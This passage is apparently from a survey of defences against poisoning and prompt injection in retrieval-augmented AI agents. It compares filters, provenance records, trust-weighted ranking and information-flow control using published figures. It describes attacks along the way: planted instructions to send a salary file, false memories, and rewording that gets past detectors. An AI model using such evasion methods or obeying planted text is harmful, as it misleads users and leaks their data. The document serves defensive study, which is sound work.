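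Trying every possible set of spans would take too long, since even 40 spans can form about a trillion sets. The software instead starts with equal weights for all spans, adjusts them in 20 small steps to raise the score, and keeps the spans with the highest weights. It keeps five spans from a short text and 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant span first in the prompt.

The researchers tested this on 694 questions about encyclopaedia passages, using a short version and a version of about 4,000 words. The planted instructions were for an unrelated task, such as writing an advertisement for shoes. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 70B over five phrasings of the attack.

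| Defence | Correct answers, short text | Attack success, short text | Correct answers, long text | Attack success, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 70.5% | 29.9% | 75.5% |
| Markers around the retrieved text | 45.2% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 58.0% |
| Request repeated after the text | 68.2% | 29.4% | 69.9% | 25.5% |
| INDIRECT-PIA (trained to detect and remove) | 69.0% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 0.0% |
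| MINE | 91.9% | 0.6% | 89.3% | 0.4% |

On short texts without an attack, MINE lowered the share of correct answers only from 92.5% to 92.2%. INDIRECT-PIA reduced the attack success rate to zero, but when an attack introduced its instruction through a natural change of subject, the model answered only 4.0% of the short-text questions correctly. The remover had probably cut out the answer along with the instruction, a loss that the attack success rate does not measure.

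Phan and colleagues also tested instructions planted in the results of an agent's tool calls. MINE cut attack success from 96.5% to 2.1% with the same model. The share of runs in which the agent produced a well-formed tool call also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%.

Checking relevance works well in these tests because an advertisement for shoes has nothing to do with the question. But the contractor's paragraph could be entirely about travel expenses, and a false statement about the claims form would score particularly high because it seems to answer the clerk's question.

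Procedures are also difficult for MINE. A question about a single fact needs one or two sentences, but a runbook may need twenty, some of which never mention the subject. MINE could drop those sentences, and it would sort the remaining steps by relevance instead of the order staff should follow. The researchers say their method of splitting text also assumes ordinary prose, so tables and program code may end up in spans too coarse to separate a planted instruction from the text around it.

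### Comparing documents with one another

An attacker who plants several documents for the same question tends to make them alike, so TrustRAG converts the retrieved documents into vectors, groups them by similarity and discards unusually tight groups. It then discards documents that contradict the language model's internal knowledge about the question.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this harms performance when there is no attack. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, an older set of encyclopaedia questions, and on NeoQA, whose questions are about invented events that no model could know about from its training.

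| Test set | Correct without any documents | Correct with all retrieved documents | Correct with TrustRAG | Documents TrustRAG discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.20% | 49.10% | 43.70% | 12.78% |
| NeoQA | 3.28% | 29.13% | 5.79% | 91.48% |

On NeoQA, the filter removed so much that the assistant did little better than with no documents. Accuracy stayed between 4.32% and 12.62% at every threshold the researchers tried for defining a tight group. On HotpotQA, the loss of accuracy looks mild, partly because the model could answer many questions from memory.

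A company wiki resembles NeoQA in this respect, since a public model was never trained on the company's expense rules. The wiki may also hold several near-copies of one genuine guide, which could form the kind of tight group that TrustRAG discards. TrustRAG was the strongest defence against the attack that Jung and colleagues were presenting, so they had a reason to look for its drawbacks. But the figures above were measured without any attack, and anyone can repeat the test with a company's own questions.

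TrustRAG also depends on the attacker planting several texts. Jung and colleagues tested it against CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single document per question, and the attack still succeeded 30.0% of the time on HotpotQA. When they planted ten such documents per question, the rate fell to 8.3%, because having several made them easier to detect. The single-document test is closer to the contractor's case, since the contractor has written only one guide.

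Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, judge each document separately. Their system, RAGuard, is unrelated to the method of the same name that retrains the retriever. It works as follows:

1. The search returns more documents than the model needs, so that planted ones are a smaller share.
2. The software splits each document in half and uses a language model to measure how improbable the wording of each half is.
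3. It discards a document if the two halves differ unusually, if either half is unusually improbable, or if the document is unusually similar to the question.
4. The best remaining documents go to the model.

"Unusually" means beyond a percentile found in a random sample of the store. With the researchers' example of 2.5%, the first check can reject 5% of genuine texts (2.5% at each end of the range) and the other two can reject 2.5% each, for a total of up to 10%. The similarity check is a problem for a company because a random sample consists mostly of pages on other subjects, so any page that answers the question well might look too similar. An FAQ entry headed with the employee's exact question would be especially at risk of rejection.

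### Why a good ranking can give no usable threshold

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) explains why excellent scores on such tests can be a poor guide to how well a filter works in use. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted text scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 1 means every planted text ranks above every genuine one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A working filter also needs a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show where to set it.

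Suppose a detector gives three genuine pages scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and three planted pages 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all six correctly. An attacker then writes differently, and three new planted pages score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. They still rank above the genuine pages, so the AUROC is still 1, but the detector misses all three. A threshold of 0.05 would have caught them, but the company had no way of knowing this beforehand, and in a large store that threshold might also flag many genuine pages that score below 0.5.

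Kumar and Sahaym produced this failure in their own detector, using planted medical texts that were shorter than the genuine ones. The detector first caught every planted text. After they added scrambled words to bring the planted texts to normal lengths, it missed 98.6% of them at its original threshold, although its AUROC fell only to 0.953. A threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms would still have missed 32.1%.

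The detector had learned that short documents were malicious, so it treated length as evidence that a document was safe. When the researchers retrained it without information about length, it missed only 2.6% in the same test. The weakness also depended on the type of model, since a set of decision trees using the same information as the original detector missed nothing. Both detectors had perfect results on the original benchmark, so a company comparing them there would not have seen this difference.

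In the worst case, the detector's ranking was also close to chance. Its AUROC on the medical texts was 0.503 after the researchers also removed the copy of the user's question, the other feature that marked a text as planted, so no threshold could have helped. The changes also made the attack less effective, because the search then returned only 18% of the planted texts.

### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

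PoisonedRAG puts a copy of the user's question in front of its planted passages, so a detector can do well just by checking whether a document contains the question word for word. Jung and colleagues built such a check and tested it on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B. PoisonedRAG succeeded 7.6% of the time, but their own attack, which doesn't copy the question, succeeded 75.2% of the time.

Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the copied question from PoisonedRAG's original passages. The search still found 93% of the edited passages. Their own version of RAGuard missed 76.3% of them, compared with 19.1% of the originals. Its AUROC dropped from 0.953 to 0.758, so in this case both the ranking and the threshold had depended on the copied question.

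Detectors can also use length as a shortcut. On the medical texts, a program that only counted words separated planted documents from genuine ones perfectly. TrustRAG's grouping step missed no planted documents at first, but it missed 82.7% after the researchers evened out the lengths. Deleting the copied question affected TrustRAG much less, probably because PoisonedRAG's five similar passages per question still formed a tight group.

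These shortcuts run through much of the published research. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations of defences:

- Eight verifiably used planted texts that contained the target question.
- Five used texts that stood out by their length or by repetition.
- Two used neither.
- The published information was insufficient to classify the other six.

Twelve of the 21 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold they used, so a reader cannot tell whether those defences filter precisely or discard most of their input.

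The researchers propose two measurements that anyone can make before running a detector: the share of planted texts that contain the question word for word, and the share whose length falls within the normal range of the genuine texts. If either value is extreme, a good result may be due to an easy clue. The measurements cannot be used to predict how a particular defence will do, since the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 comparisons. The study is also small, with 40 test questions per collection, one retriever and no reranker, and most of the defences are the researchers' own versions. The PoisonedRAG result is the best supported because it uses the original attack texts and a single, easily repeated change.

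The benchmarks in this survey mostly concern false answers. The tests of nokast-secureRAG and of Yin and colleagues' retrained guard had a similar weakness, because they reused the kinds of attack seen in training. A fairer test would use attacks written by people who had not seen the training data.

### A thousand false alarms for ten planted chunks

Suppose a company scans a store of 100,000 chunks, of which ten are planted. Its detector catches 95% of planted chunks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, which is better than any detector in Rai's table managed on false alarms. It would flag 9.5 planted chunks on average and 0.01 × 99,990, or about 1,000, genuine ones. The share of correct alarms is

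9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.94%

So more than 99 in 100 alarms would be false. The scan would produce about 2,600 false alarms at nokast-secureRAG's measured rates and about 69,000 at Prompt Guard's. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 genuine chunks.

Ten planted chunks may be a high estimate. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections on 11,700 pages, roughly one in 100,000. The rate inside company wikis is unknown.

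If the software blocks whatever it flags, the agent loses about 1,000 genuine chunks, probably including many procedures. If it sends them to a person instead, and each takes three minutes to review, the first scan requires about 50 hours of work. After that, the company needs to check only new and changed text. At 200 chunks a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means two false alarms a day, which a small team could handle.

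Reviewers could avoid setting a threshold by reading the highest-scoring chunks first, but this requires a very accurate ranking. With an AUROC of 0.953, about 4,700 genuine chunks would rank above a planted one on average in a store of this size.

Running a second detector on the flagged chunks helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent detectors with the rates above would both flag about nine planted chunks and ten genuine ones, so nearly half of their shared flags would be correct. Detectors trained on similar examples are likely to wrongly flag the same runbooks, which would leave far more than ten false alarms.

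A company can estimate its false-alarm rate by running the detector on a random sample of chunks and counting the alarms, since nearly all its pages are genuine. If 1,000 chunks produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 300 false alarms in a store of 100,000 chunks.

### The case for cheap filters

Attackers who know a published detector and design against it generally succeed far more often than its headline results suggest.

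Defenders can answer that many attackers make no such effort. The injections Forcepoint found on public web pages often used stock phrases, and in Li and colleagues' tests, a filter worked well against explicit instructions aimed at a weak model. A company that runs a small open model to save money or protect privacy therefore gains more from a filter than one that uses a recent commercial model.

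Filters also run quickly in batches. In Rai's tests, Prompt Guard took about 6 milliseconds per text this way, ProtectAI's classifier took 13, and nokast-secureRAG took 37. But nokast-secureRAG took about 300 to 400 milliseconds for a single text, mainly because it writes out its reasoning first. Using it to check ten chunks one after another would add at least three seconds to an answer, so it suits scanning at upload better than checking while the user waits.

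Rai argues that a local filter can pay for itself by closing a single route for stolen data, and cites IBM's 2024 estimate that an average breach costs $4.88 million. This comparison leaves out how likely the filter is to prevent a breach and the staff time spent on false alarms. A fast filter with few false alarms could still pay for itself even if it had only a small chance of preventing a breach in any given year. If running it and handling its alarms cost $20,000 a year, it would break even by preventing one average breach in about 240 years.

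A filter that removes a suspect chunk can also alert staff to an attack. If the chunk came from a wiki page, an investigator can use the page's edit history to find the account that made the change, then check what else it has edited. An attacker who tries many wordings gives the filter many chances to flag one. But alerts help only if someone reads them, and staff who have dismissed several hundred false ones may well dismiss a real one too.

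## Experiments with records of where a document came from

Phrase lists and trained detectors miss the false-fact version of the contractor's guide, but a company can check where a page came from without judging what it says. A provenance record for the two travel pages might look like this:

| Field | Contractor's guide | Finance's official page |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A contractor's account | The finance department's account |
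| Channel | Wiki editor | Wiki editor |
| Last change | Last week | Three years ago |
| Approver | None | Head of finance |
| Content hash | Matches the current text | Matches the current text |
| Signature | None | Finance department's key |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a different hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a text, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

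A valid signature shows that a page came from whoever controls the key and has not changed since it was signed, but not that the page is true. A finance team could sign a page with the wrong deadline, and a contractor with a key could sign a false guide.

A company can use such records in three ways:

- exclude documents that are not on a register of known ones
- raise or lower a document in the search results according to how far it trusts the source
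- show the source to the model, so that the model can take it into account

### Ranking memories by trust

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested trust-weighted ranking in Aegis, an open-source program that stores an agent's memories between conversations. Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs, develops Aegis, but the results are mostly unfavorable to the product, so commercial interest is less of a worry than with most vendor research.

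The test used LongMemEval, a public set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short conversations that stated it. For example, when the correct answer was 20 Spotify playlists, the planted conversations gave the number as 15. They reused the question's wording but contained no instructions, and nobody revised them to improve their ranking. The 360 planted conversations made up about 1.2% of the memory store.

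Aegis screens each new memory with a series of checks, ending with a language model. In a separate test, this screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections. It stopped none of the 360 false memories, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

Aegis also ranks memories by a weighted sum:

score(m) = w_s·sim(q, m) + w_t·τ(m) + w_e·e(m) + w_d·d(m) + w_p·p(m)

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the question q and the memory m, and τ (tau) is a trust value for the channel the memory came through. The last three terms cover how useful the memory has been, its age and other provenance data. The trust value is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages and tool output, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones such as the user's own conversations, 0.85 for privileged ones and 1 for the system itself. This penalty stays the same however the text is phrased,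 unlike down-ranking by wording.

The planted memories were more similar to the question than the genuine evidence was, by 0.32. Suppose a planted memory has a similarity of 0.82 and a genuine one 0.50, and the last three terms are equal and can be left out. The two settings that Karunanidhi tested then give these scores:

| Setting | Planted memory (untrusted) | Genuine memory (internal) |
|---|---|---|
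| Default: w_s = 0.60, w_t = 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.82 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.492 | 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.405 |
| Higher trust weight: w_s = 0.45, w_t = 0.35 | 0.45 × 0.82 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.369 | 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.470 |

The planted memory outranks the internal one at the default setting but not at the higher trust weight. An untrusted memory outranks an internal one only if its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. This threshold is 0.175 at the default setting and 0.544 at the higher trust weight, while the planted memories' lead is 0.32.

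The measured results follow this arithmetic. The model received the 15 highest-ranked memories for each question.

| Condition | Correct answers | Planted share of the 15 memories | Planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weighting | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, default setting | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, higher trust weight | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

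Every installation of Aegis came with the default setting switched on, but it made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The higher weight recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

### Honest text from untrusted channels

In that test, only the planted memories had the untrusted label, so the label identified them perfectly. Karunanidhi built two more stores to test what happens when legitimate text has the same label.

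In one test, 18.7% of the memories were genuine but untrusted, and the same planted memories were also present. The higher trust weight raised the share of correct answers from 31.7% to 70.0%. This overstates the benefit because none of the genuine untrusted memories contained an answer, so ranking them lower removed distractions as well as the attack.

The other store contained no planted memories, but the memories that held the answers were labelled untrusted. Without trust weighting, the model answered 85.8% of the questions correctly. With the higher weight, it answered 4.2% correctly, and it received no memory containing the answer for any of the 120 questions. It nearly always declined to answer rather than make something up.

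The earlier pair of memories shows why. If the genuine memory with a similarity of 0.50 has an untrusted label, it scores 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. An internal memory unrelated to the question still scores 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, so any 15 internal memories would keep the answer out. The planted memory, at 0.369, would still outrank internal memories with a similarity below about 0.28. The higher weight therefore does more to keep out genuine untrusted text than text written to resemble the question. This fits the first test, where planted memories still took an average of 1.3 of the 15 places.

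Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in this formula, because any weight that offsets an attacker's advantage will also rank honest text from untrusted channels too low to be retrieved. The experiment tried only two weights, so the conclusion depends on the arithmetic. The smallest weight that cancels an attacker's lead of 0.32 would put the honest untrusted memory below every internal memory with a similarity above 0.18. In a store where most memories are at least loosely related to the question, that would usually exclude it. A usable weight might exist with a different embedding model that produces a wider spread of similarities.

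Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places in the retrieved results untrusted text can take, but has not built or tested this. A limit would guarantee space for trusted text however well an attacker imitated the question, and would also stop trusted text from taking every place. However, planted text would often take the untrusted places ahead of honest text because it is closer to the question. A limit of three places out of 15 would have admitted all three planted memories in the first test.

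Aegis stores an agent's memories, and the test data were one person's conversations, so the percentages cannot be applied to a company wiki, which has longer pages, many authors and several levels of authority. But the arithmetic applies to any search that adds a trust value to a similarity score, and a wiki has plenty of honest text from weakly trusted authors, such as a contractor's notes that may be the only description of the system he installed.

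### A trust score tested on labelled attacks

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, combined provenance with other signals. Their system screens each document's text, ranks the survivors by trust, and then has three language models vote on the answer. The trust score for a document d is

trust(d) = 0.45·prov(d) + 0.35·c(d) + 0.20·rel(d)

The provenance value, prov, is 1.0 for a source on an approved list, 0.5 for an unknown source and 0.1 for a source the company already distrusts. The consistency value, c, measures how many words the document shares with the other search results, and rel is the document's relevance to the question. The software drops documents that score below 0.35.

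The whole system cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts from 79% to 1% in a collection of 2.68 million passages. The researchers then removed the copied question from the planted documents and gave them plausible titles. All 500 passed the text screen, and the revised attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence.

The trust score failed to prevent this even though the researchers had tagged every planted document as poisoned, which gave each one the lowest provenance value. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that a company that could tag every poisoned document would already have solved the problem.

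A document with that tag can still outscore a genuine page. In an invented example, a tagged document scores 0.9 for both consistency and relevance, so its trust score is 0.045 + 0.315 + 0.18 = 0.54. A genuine page from an unknown source, with a consistency of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.6, gets 0.225 + 0.175 + 0.12 = 0.52. Planted documents can score high on consistency because they tend to resemble one another. When they made up four of the five search results, one of them had the highest trust score for 32% of questions in this collection and 63% in HotpotQA.

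Karunanidhi's formula and this one fail in a similar way because both add provenance to quantities that the attacker can raise by choosing the right words. Good wording can therefore make up for a low trust value.

### A register of approved documents

Excluding unregistered documents avoids this trade-off, because a document missing from the list is rejected however high its similarity. The most detailed test is in a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026). It uses the UK government's official guidance on building regulations, which specifies values such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

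The guidance was stored in LightRAG, an open-source system that indexes each document in two ways. It splits the text into chunks, and it uses a language model to extract a knowledge graph, which is a network of the things mentioned in the documents and the relations between them, with a short description of each. Both the chunks and the descriptions can go into the prompt.

The defence relied on a manifest, a list of the official files with their sources and hashes. At retrieval, a chunk gained trust points if its file was on the list and its hash matched, and lost them if it could not be traced to the list. Its ranking score also included similarity and signs of unusual text, but the difference in trust points was large enough to push the planted chunks out of the results.

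The main test covered 150 questions, 72 of which had five planted documents each. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal.

| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers, attacked questions | Correct answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
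| Check of each answer against its cited evidence | 4.6% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The last defence achieved its low attack success rate mostly by refusing to answer. With the manifest filter, the system refused none of the attacked questions. In a related run with all the defences on, the search found about 55 planted chunks per attacked question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document. The filter removed the planted chunks because they were not on the list, without checking whether they were true.

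The manifest check did little harm partly because the design put every genuine document on the manifest, so they all received the same trust points and kept their relative order. The check for signs of unusual text could do more harm. In a separate test on a store without planted documents, one version of it left accuracy unchanged, while another lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points.

He's thesis also tested attackers who knew how the defences worked. They made the planted text look less unusual, changed values the other checks didn't cover, or added supporting sentences. None of them did better against the full defence, but they were also unable to add files to the manifest. The experiment therefore shows that rewording does not help an unregistered document, but it did not test how hard it would be to get one registered.

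### Summaries and graph entries without a source

The manifest filter still let through five successful attacks in 216 answers, although none of those answers cited a planted chunk. He's thesis traced the likely route by examining the full prompts for two questions with such successes in a later run. Each question was tried three times, and in all six prompts the false claim appeared in the knowledge graph's descriptions but not in any chunk.

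LightRAG had read the planted documents while building its index and written their claims into the graph. The filter checked the source of every chunk, but it could not check the source of a description in the graph, because a description could combine material from several documents and the graph did not record which ones.

A test with a genuine document revealed the same gap. The thesis added a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and asked 20 questions that depended on it:

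| Status of the amendment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not in the store | 3 of 20 |
| In the store but not on the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the store and on the manifest | 16 of 20 |

The filter seems harmless to new documents that nobody has registered yet only because it failed to keep the amendment out. For 14 of the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording, that wording reached the model through the graph, and it never arrived in a chunk. A filter that also covered the graph would probably have brought the number of correct answers close to the three achieved without the amendment.

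The thesis recommends checking documents before indexing rather than at retrieval, so that an unregistered file never enters the graph. If the company also wants to index less trusted text, every passage derived from that text needs to inherit its label.

This also applies to ordinary wikis without a knowledge graph, because assistants write summaries, translations, FAQ entries and meeting notes there too. If the clerk's agent combines the finance page and the contractor's guide into one summary, a cautious rule would give the summary the lower of the two trust levels. The record should also list both sources, so that if the company later deletes the contractor's guide, it can find the summary and delete or rebuild it.

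Under the cautious rule, a monthly digest of 30 pages would become untrusted if one page quoted a customer's ticket, and over time much of the wiki could end up with the lowest label. Recording the source of each paragraph would limit the spread, but this is difficult when a language model merges several sources into one sentence.

An attacker can exploit the loss of labels. According to Karunanidhi's summary, Louck (2026) describes three ways to make untrusted text appear trusted: having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, and creating several sources that seem to confirm one another. Louck argues that the system must fix a text's origin when it is first written and prevent later processing from raising its trust level. Otherwise, a proof that assumes correct labels would not apply to the real system.

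### Showing the source to the model

A company may prefer to keep doubtful pages available and tell the model where they came from. There is limited evidence that this works. A thesis by He cites an experiment by J. Liang and colleagues (2026), who attached a credibility label to each entry in a knowledge base. This simple measure greatly reduced the success rate of an attack on the knowledge graph, from 89.2% to 45.7%, but the model still accepted nearly half of the planted claims.

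Many agents receive no information about where a document came from. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) attacked a working knowledge graph of 42 million entries that described a large body of program code. In one scenario, they added entries for a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned user input before it reached a database. The agents' search tool returned the entries with no record of who had created them or when.

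When asked directly whether the code was protected against SQL injection, nine models accepted the false entries in all 269 valid trials. But when three of these models were given an open-ended request to analyse the code's security, they accepted the false claim in only 3% to 55% of trials. The nine models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer ones might be more careful.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that search tools return the creator, the time of the last change and the channel with every entry. They say this would have exposed the new entries in five of their six scenarios, because normal entries came from an automatic import and the new ones came from interactive sessions, but they did not test it. The connections to this graph shared one database login, so a "created by" field might have shown the same account for everybody. Author records are useful only if each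 person and each agent has a separate account.

In the sixth scenario, the attacker edited a genuine entry to mark an existing function as safe and name the security team as its reviewer. Three models accepted the change in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when they were shown the entry before and after the edit. They treated it as an ordinary update, which is reasonable, since developers do fix and review functions. The models were not shown who made the edit, so the experiment leaves open whether the editor's name would have helped.

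Text about a document's origin can be part of the attack. The attacker created the false reviewer by typing the security team's name into the entry, and the contractor could likewise start his wiki guide with "Approved by finance". The software therefore has to take the author and approver from its login and approval systems, store them separately from the page, and present them to the model in a form that page text cannot imitate.

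He's thesis found that this kind of claim can mislead a model. The experiment used three planted notices that falsely announced 2026 amendments to the building guidance, with no defence in place. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that an amendment had replaced the earlier rule. For one stair, the answers gave the correct width, 800 mm, as the old requirement and the false width, 900 mm, as the new one.

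Checking a claim against an independent source worked better than general warnings. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool that searched the source code, and acceptance of the false entry fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%. Each model had at most ten valid trials. Instructions to verify all tool results had no measurable effect. For the false travel guide, an agent could look up the claims form's address in the payroll system, which the contractor cannot edit.

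### Insiders with valid accounts

Provenance is most useful against outsiders. When an employee edits a page, as Bob does in the Confluence scenario, the record of the edit is accurate and gives no reason for suspicion.

Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGShield, a system that addresses this case. The attacker is an insider with valid credentials who changes one number in a legitimate document, for instance raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edited document's vector stays almost identical to the original's (cosine similarity above 0.999), so the search retrieves it as readily as before, and a check for unusual vectors has almost nothing to detect.

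A hash reveals the edit only if the company waits for someone to approve a new version before registering it. The edited page's hash will then not match the register, and the software can exclude the page or keep using the old version. It will do the same with every honest correction until someone approves it. If the wiki automatically registers each saved version, the edited page has a valid hash.

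RAGShield extracts numerical claims and compares them with several other sources and with a calendar of expected updates. For example, a new tax deduction is plausible at the start of a tax year but needs a closer look if it appears mid-year. This method needs a second source for each number, which a company may not have for its internal rules.

A high trust value can even protect an insider's poisoned page. TriShieldRAG removes documents that score below 0.35, but any document from an approved source scores at least 0.45 for provenance alone. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the system will never drop a correctly labelled clean document. The same guarantee covers a false document from an approved account, whether the account's owner wrote it or someone used a stolen password.

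### Two new pages with the same record

Suppose two contractors each add a travel guide on the same afternoon, and only one of the guides is false. Both records show a contractor's account, the wiki editor as the channel, the same date and no approver. The names and hashes differ, but neither indicates which guide is false. A rule based on the type of author, the channel and the date has to treat the guides alike, so it will either admit the false one or exclude the accurate one.

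If poisoned pages are rare, excluding every new contractor page would hide many legitimate pages for each poisoned one. Adjusting the trust weight changes how high such pages rank, but it cannot separate a poisoned page from a legitimate one if both have the same provenance record and are equally similar to the question.

The building regulations present the same problem. A new official amendment and a forged one are both missing from the manifest on the day they appear, and users particularly need new amendments. A signature can help here, because the government could sign its amendments with a key that the forger does not have. A signature would not distinguish the two contractors, because both have legitimate accounts.

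A company could reduce the problem by deciding which department has authority over each subject. The agent would then accept instructions about expense claims only from pages that finance had written or signed, while still using a contractor's notes about his own project. This rule would exclude both travel guides, including the legitimate one, but the agent could still answer the question from finance's page. The company would have to assign an owner to each subject and keep the list up to date. Many wiki pages, such as tips for an unreliable printer, have no obvious owner, so someone would have to read them to know whether they were safe to use.

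## What can be proved about systems that track untrusted text

Besides using a provenance record for ranking, software can use it to give each piece of text a trust label, carry the label along as the agent works, and refuse certain actions once untrusted text might have influenced them. This is information-flow control, which computer scientists have applied to ordinary programs since the 1970s. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so researchers can prove statements about it that hold however an attack is worded. Each proof rests on assumptions, some of which fit a company wiki badly.

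### Labels and a fixed rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the method for agents. In the simplest version, every text is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything computed from several texts gets the lowest trust among them, an operation written ⊔ and called a join:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt affected a language model's output. The surrounding software therefore gives the output the joined label of everything in the prompt. When the model requests a tool call, the software checks the label of the request, ℓ_f, and the labels of its arguments, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. It carries out a consequential action, such as sending a message or paying a bill, only if

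ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

A second kind of label lists who may read a text. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. The software sends a text only if everyone who would receive it is on the text's list.

Suppose the clerk's company trusts pages by the finance department but not pages by contractors. The clerk's question and the official travel page are trusted, but the contractor's guide is not, so a prompt containing all three is labelled U. If the model follows the planted order and generates a request to send the salary file, that request is also labelled U, and the software blocks it, however the order is worded. The reader list would also block this message, because the outside address isn't on it, but that list alone would not stop an order to delete a file.

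The written answer has no such protection, so the clerk may still read that finance has moved all claims to a new web form. The rule can also block her own requests. If she asks the agent to look up the travel rules and message them to a colleague, the software refuses to send the message because it comes from the same untrusted prompt.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models to avoid this problem. One plans the task and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the systems CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of this pattern.

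*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and academic partners. The planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before the system retrieves any documents. A separate interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model when the program needs to read text, and checks each tool call against security policies. A retrieved page can supply values to the program but cannot add steps. This guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, the policies are right and the interpreter works correctly. In the paper's tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

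FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns text less trusted than the current prompt, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can call a tool to send the contents to a colleague without receiving them itself. The decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted text. A policy can therefore allow the message even though its body is untrusted, and the contractor's paragraph would still reach the colleague's inbox.

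If the task needs a summary, the quarantined model writes one, and the software stores it in another untrusted variable. A planted instruction can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to leave the summary empty.

In some tasks, the planner needs information from the text to choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list, and a policy can let the planner act on that answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold a new instruction, but it can still do harm if the question is badly chosen. For example, if an agent asks whether a page shows a claim as approved and pays if the answer is yes, the page's author can decide whether the claim is paid.

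### What the FIDES proof covers

The software checks every consequential call before making it, so the rule on untrusted requests holds by construction. The formal proof concerns confidentiality. It establishes a property called explicit secrecy, which compares two possible stores of data, d₁ and d₂, that are identical in everything public and may differ in their secrets. If g is the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls, then

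d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

where =_L means "identical in everything public". The same calls therefore leave the same public traces, whatever the secrets are.

The property does not cover what someone can learn from the choice of calls. Suppose an agent reads a salary and then posts "approved" in a public channel if it is above a limit and "rejected" if it is not. Neither word contains the salary, but anyone in the channel learns which side of the limit it falls on. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would rule this out, but rejected it because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. Their proof also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, and it assumes a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

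A more practical gap is that the paper checks policies only before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. Several of the attacks on real assistants sent data out through an image address in the reply. Costa and colleagues point out that the same framework can also check replies, but a company has to know that its chat window makes this necessary.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without rules. When FIDES used its variables but not its rules, 21 attacks succeeded, about as many as against the best earlier defence they compared. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with the rules on.

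AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES. The researchers reached zero by inspecting such cases by hand and excluding attacks that the software had in fact blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered text, which would include a false statement in an answer. The labels were also as good as they could be, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark used.

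The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
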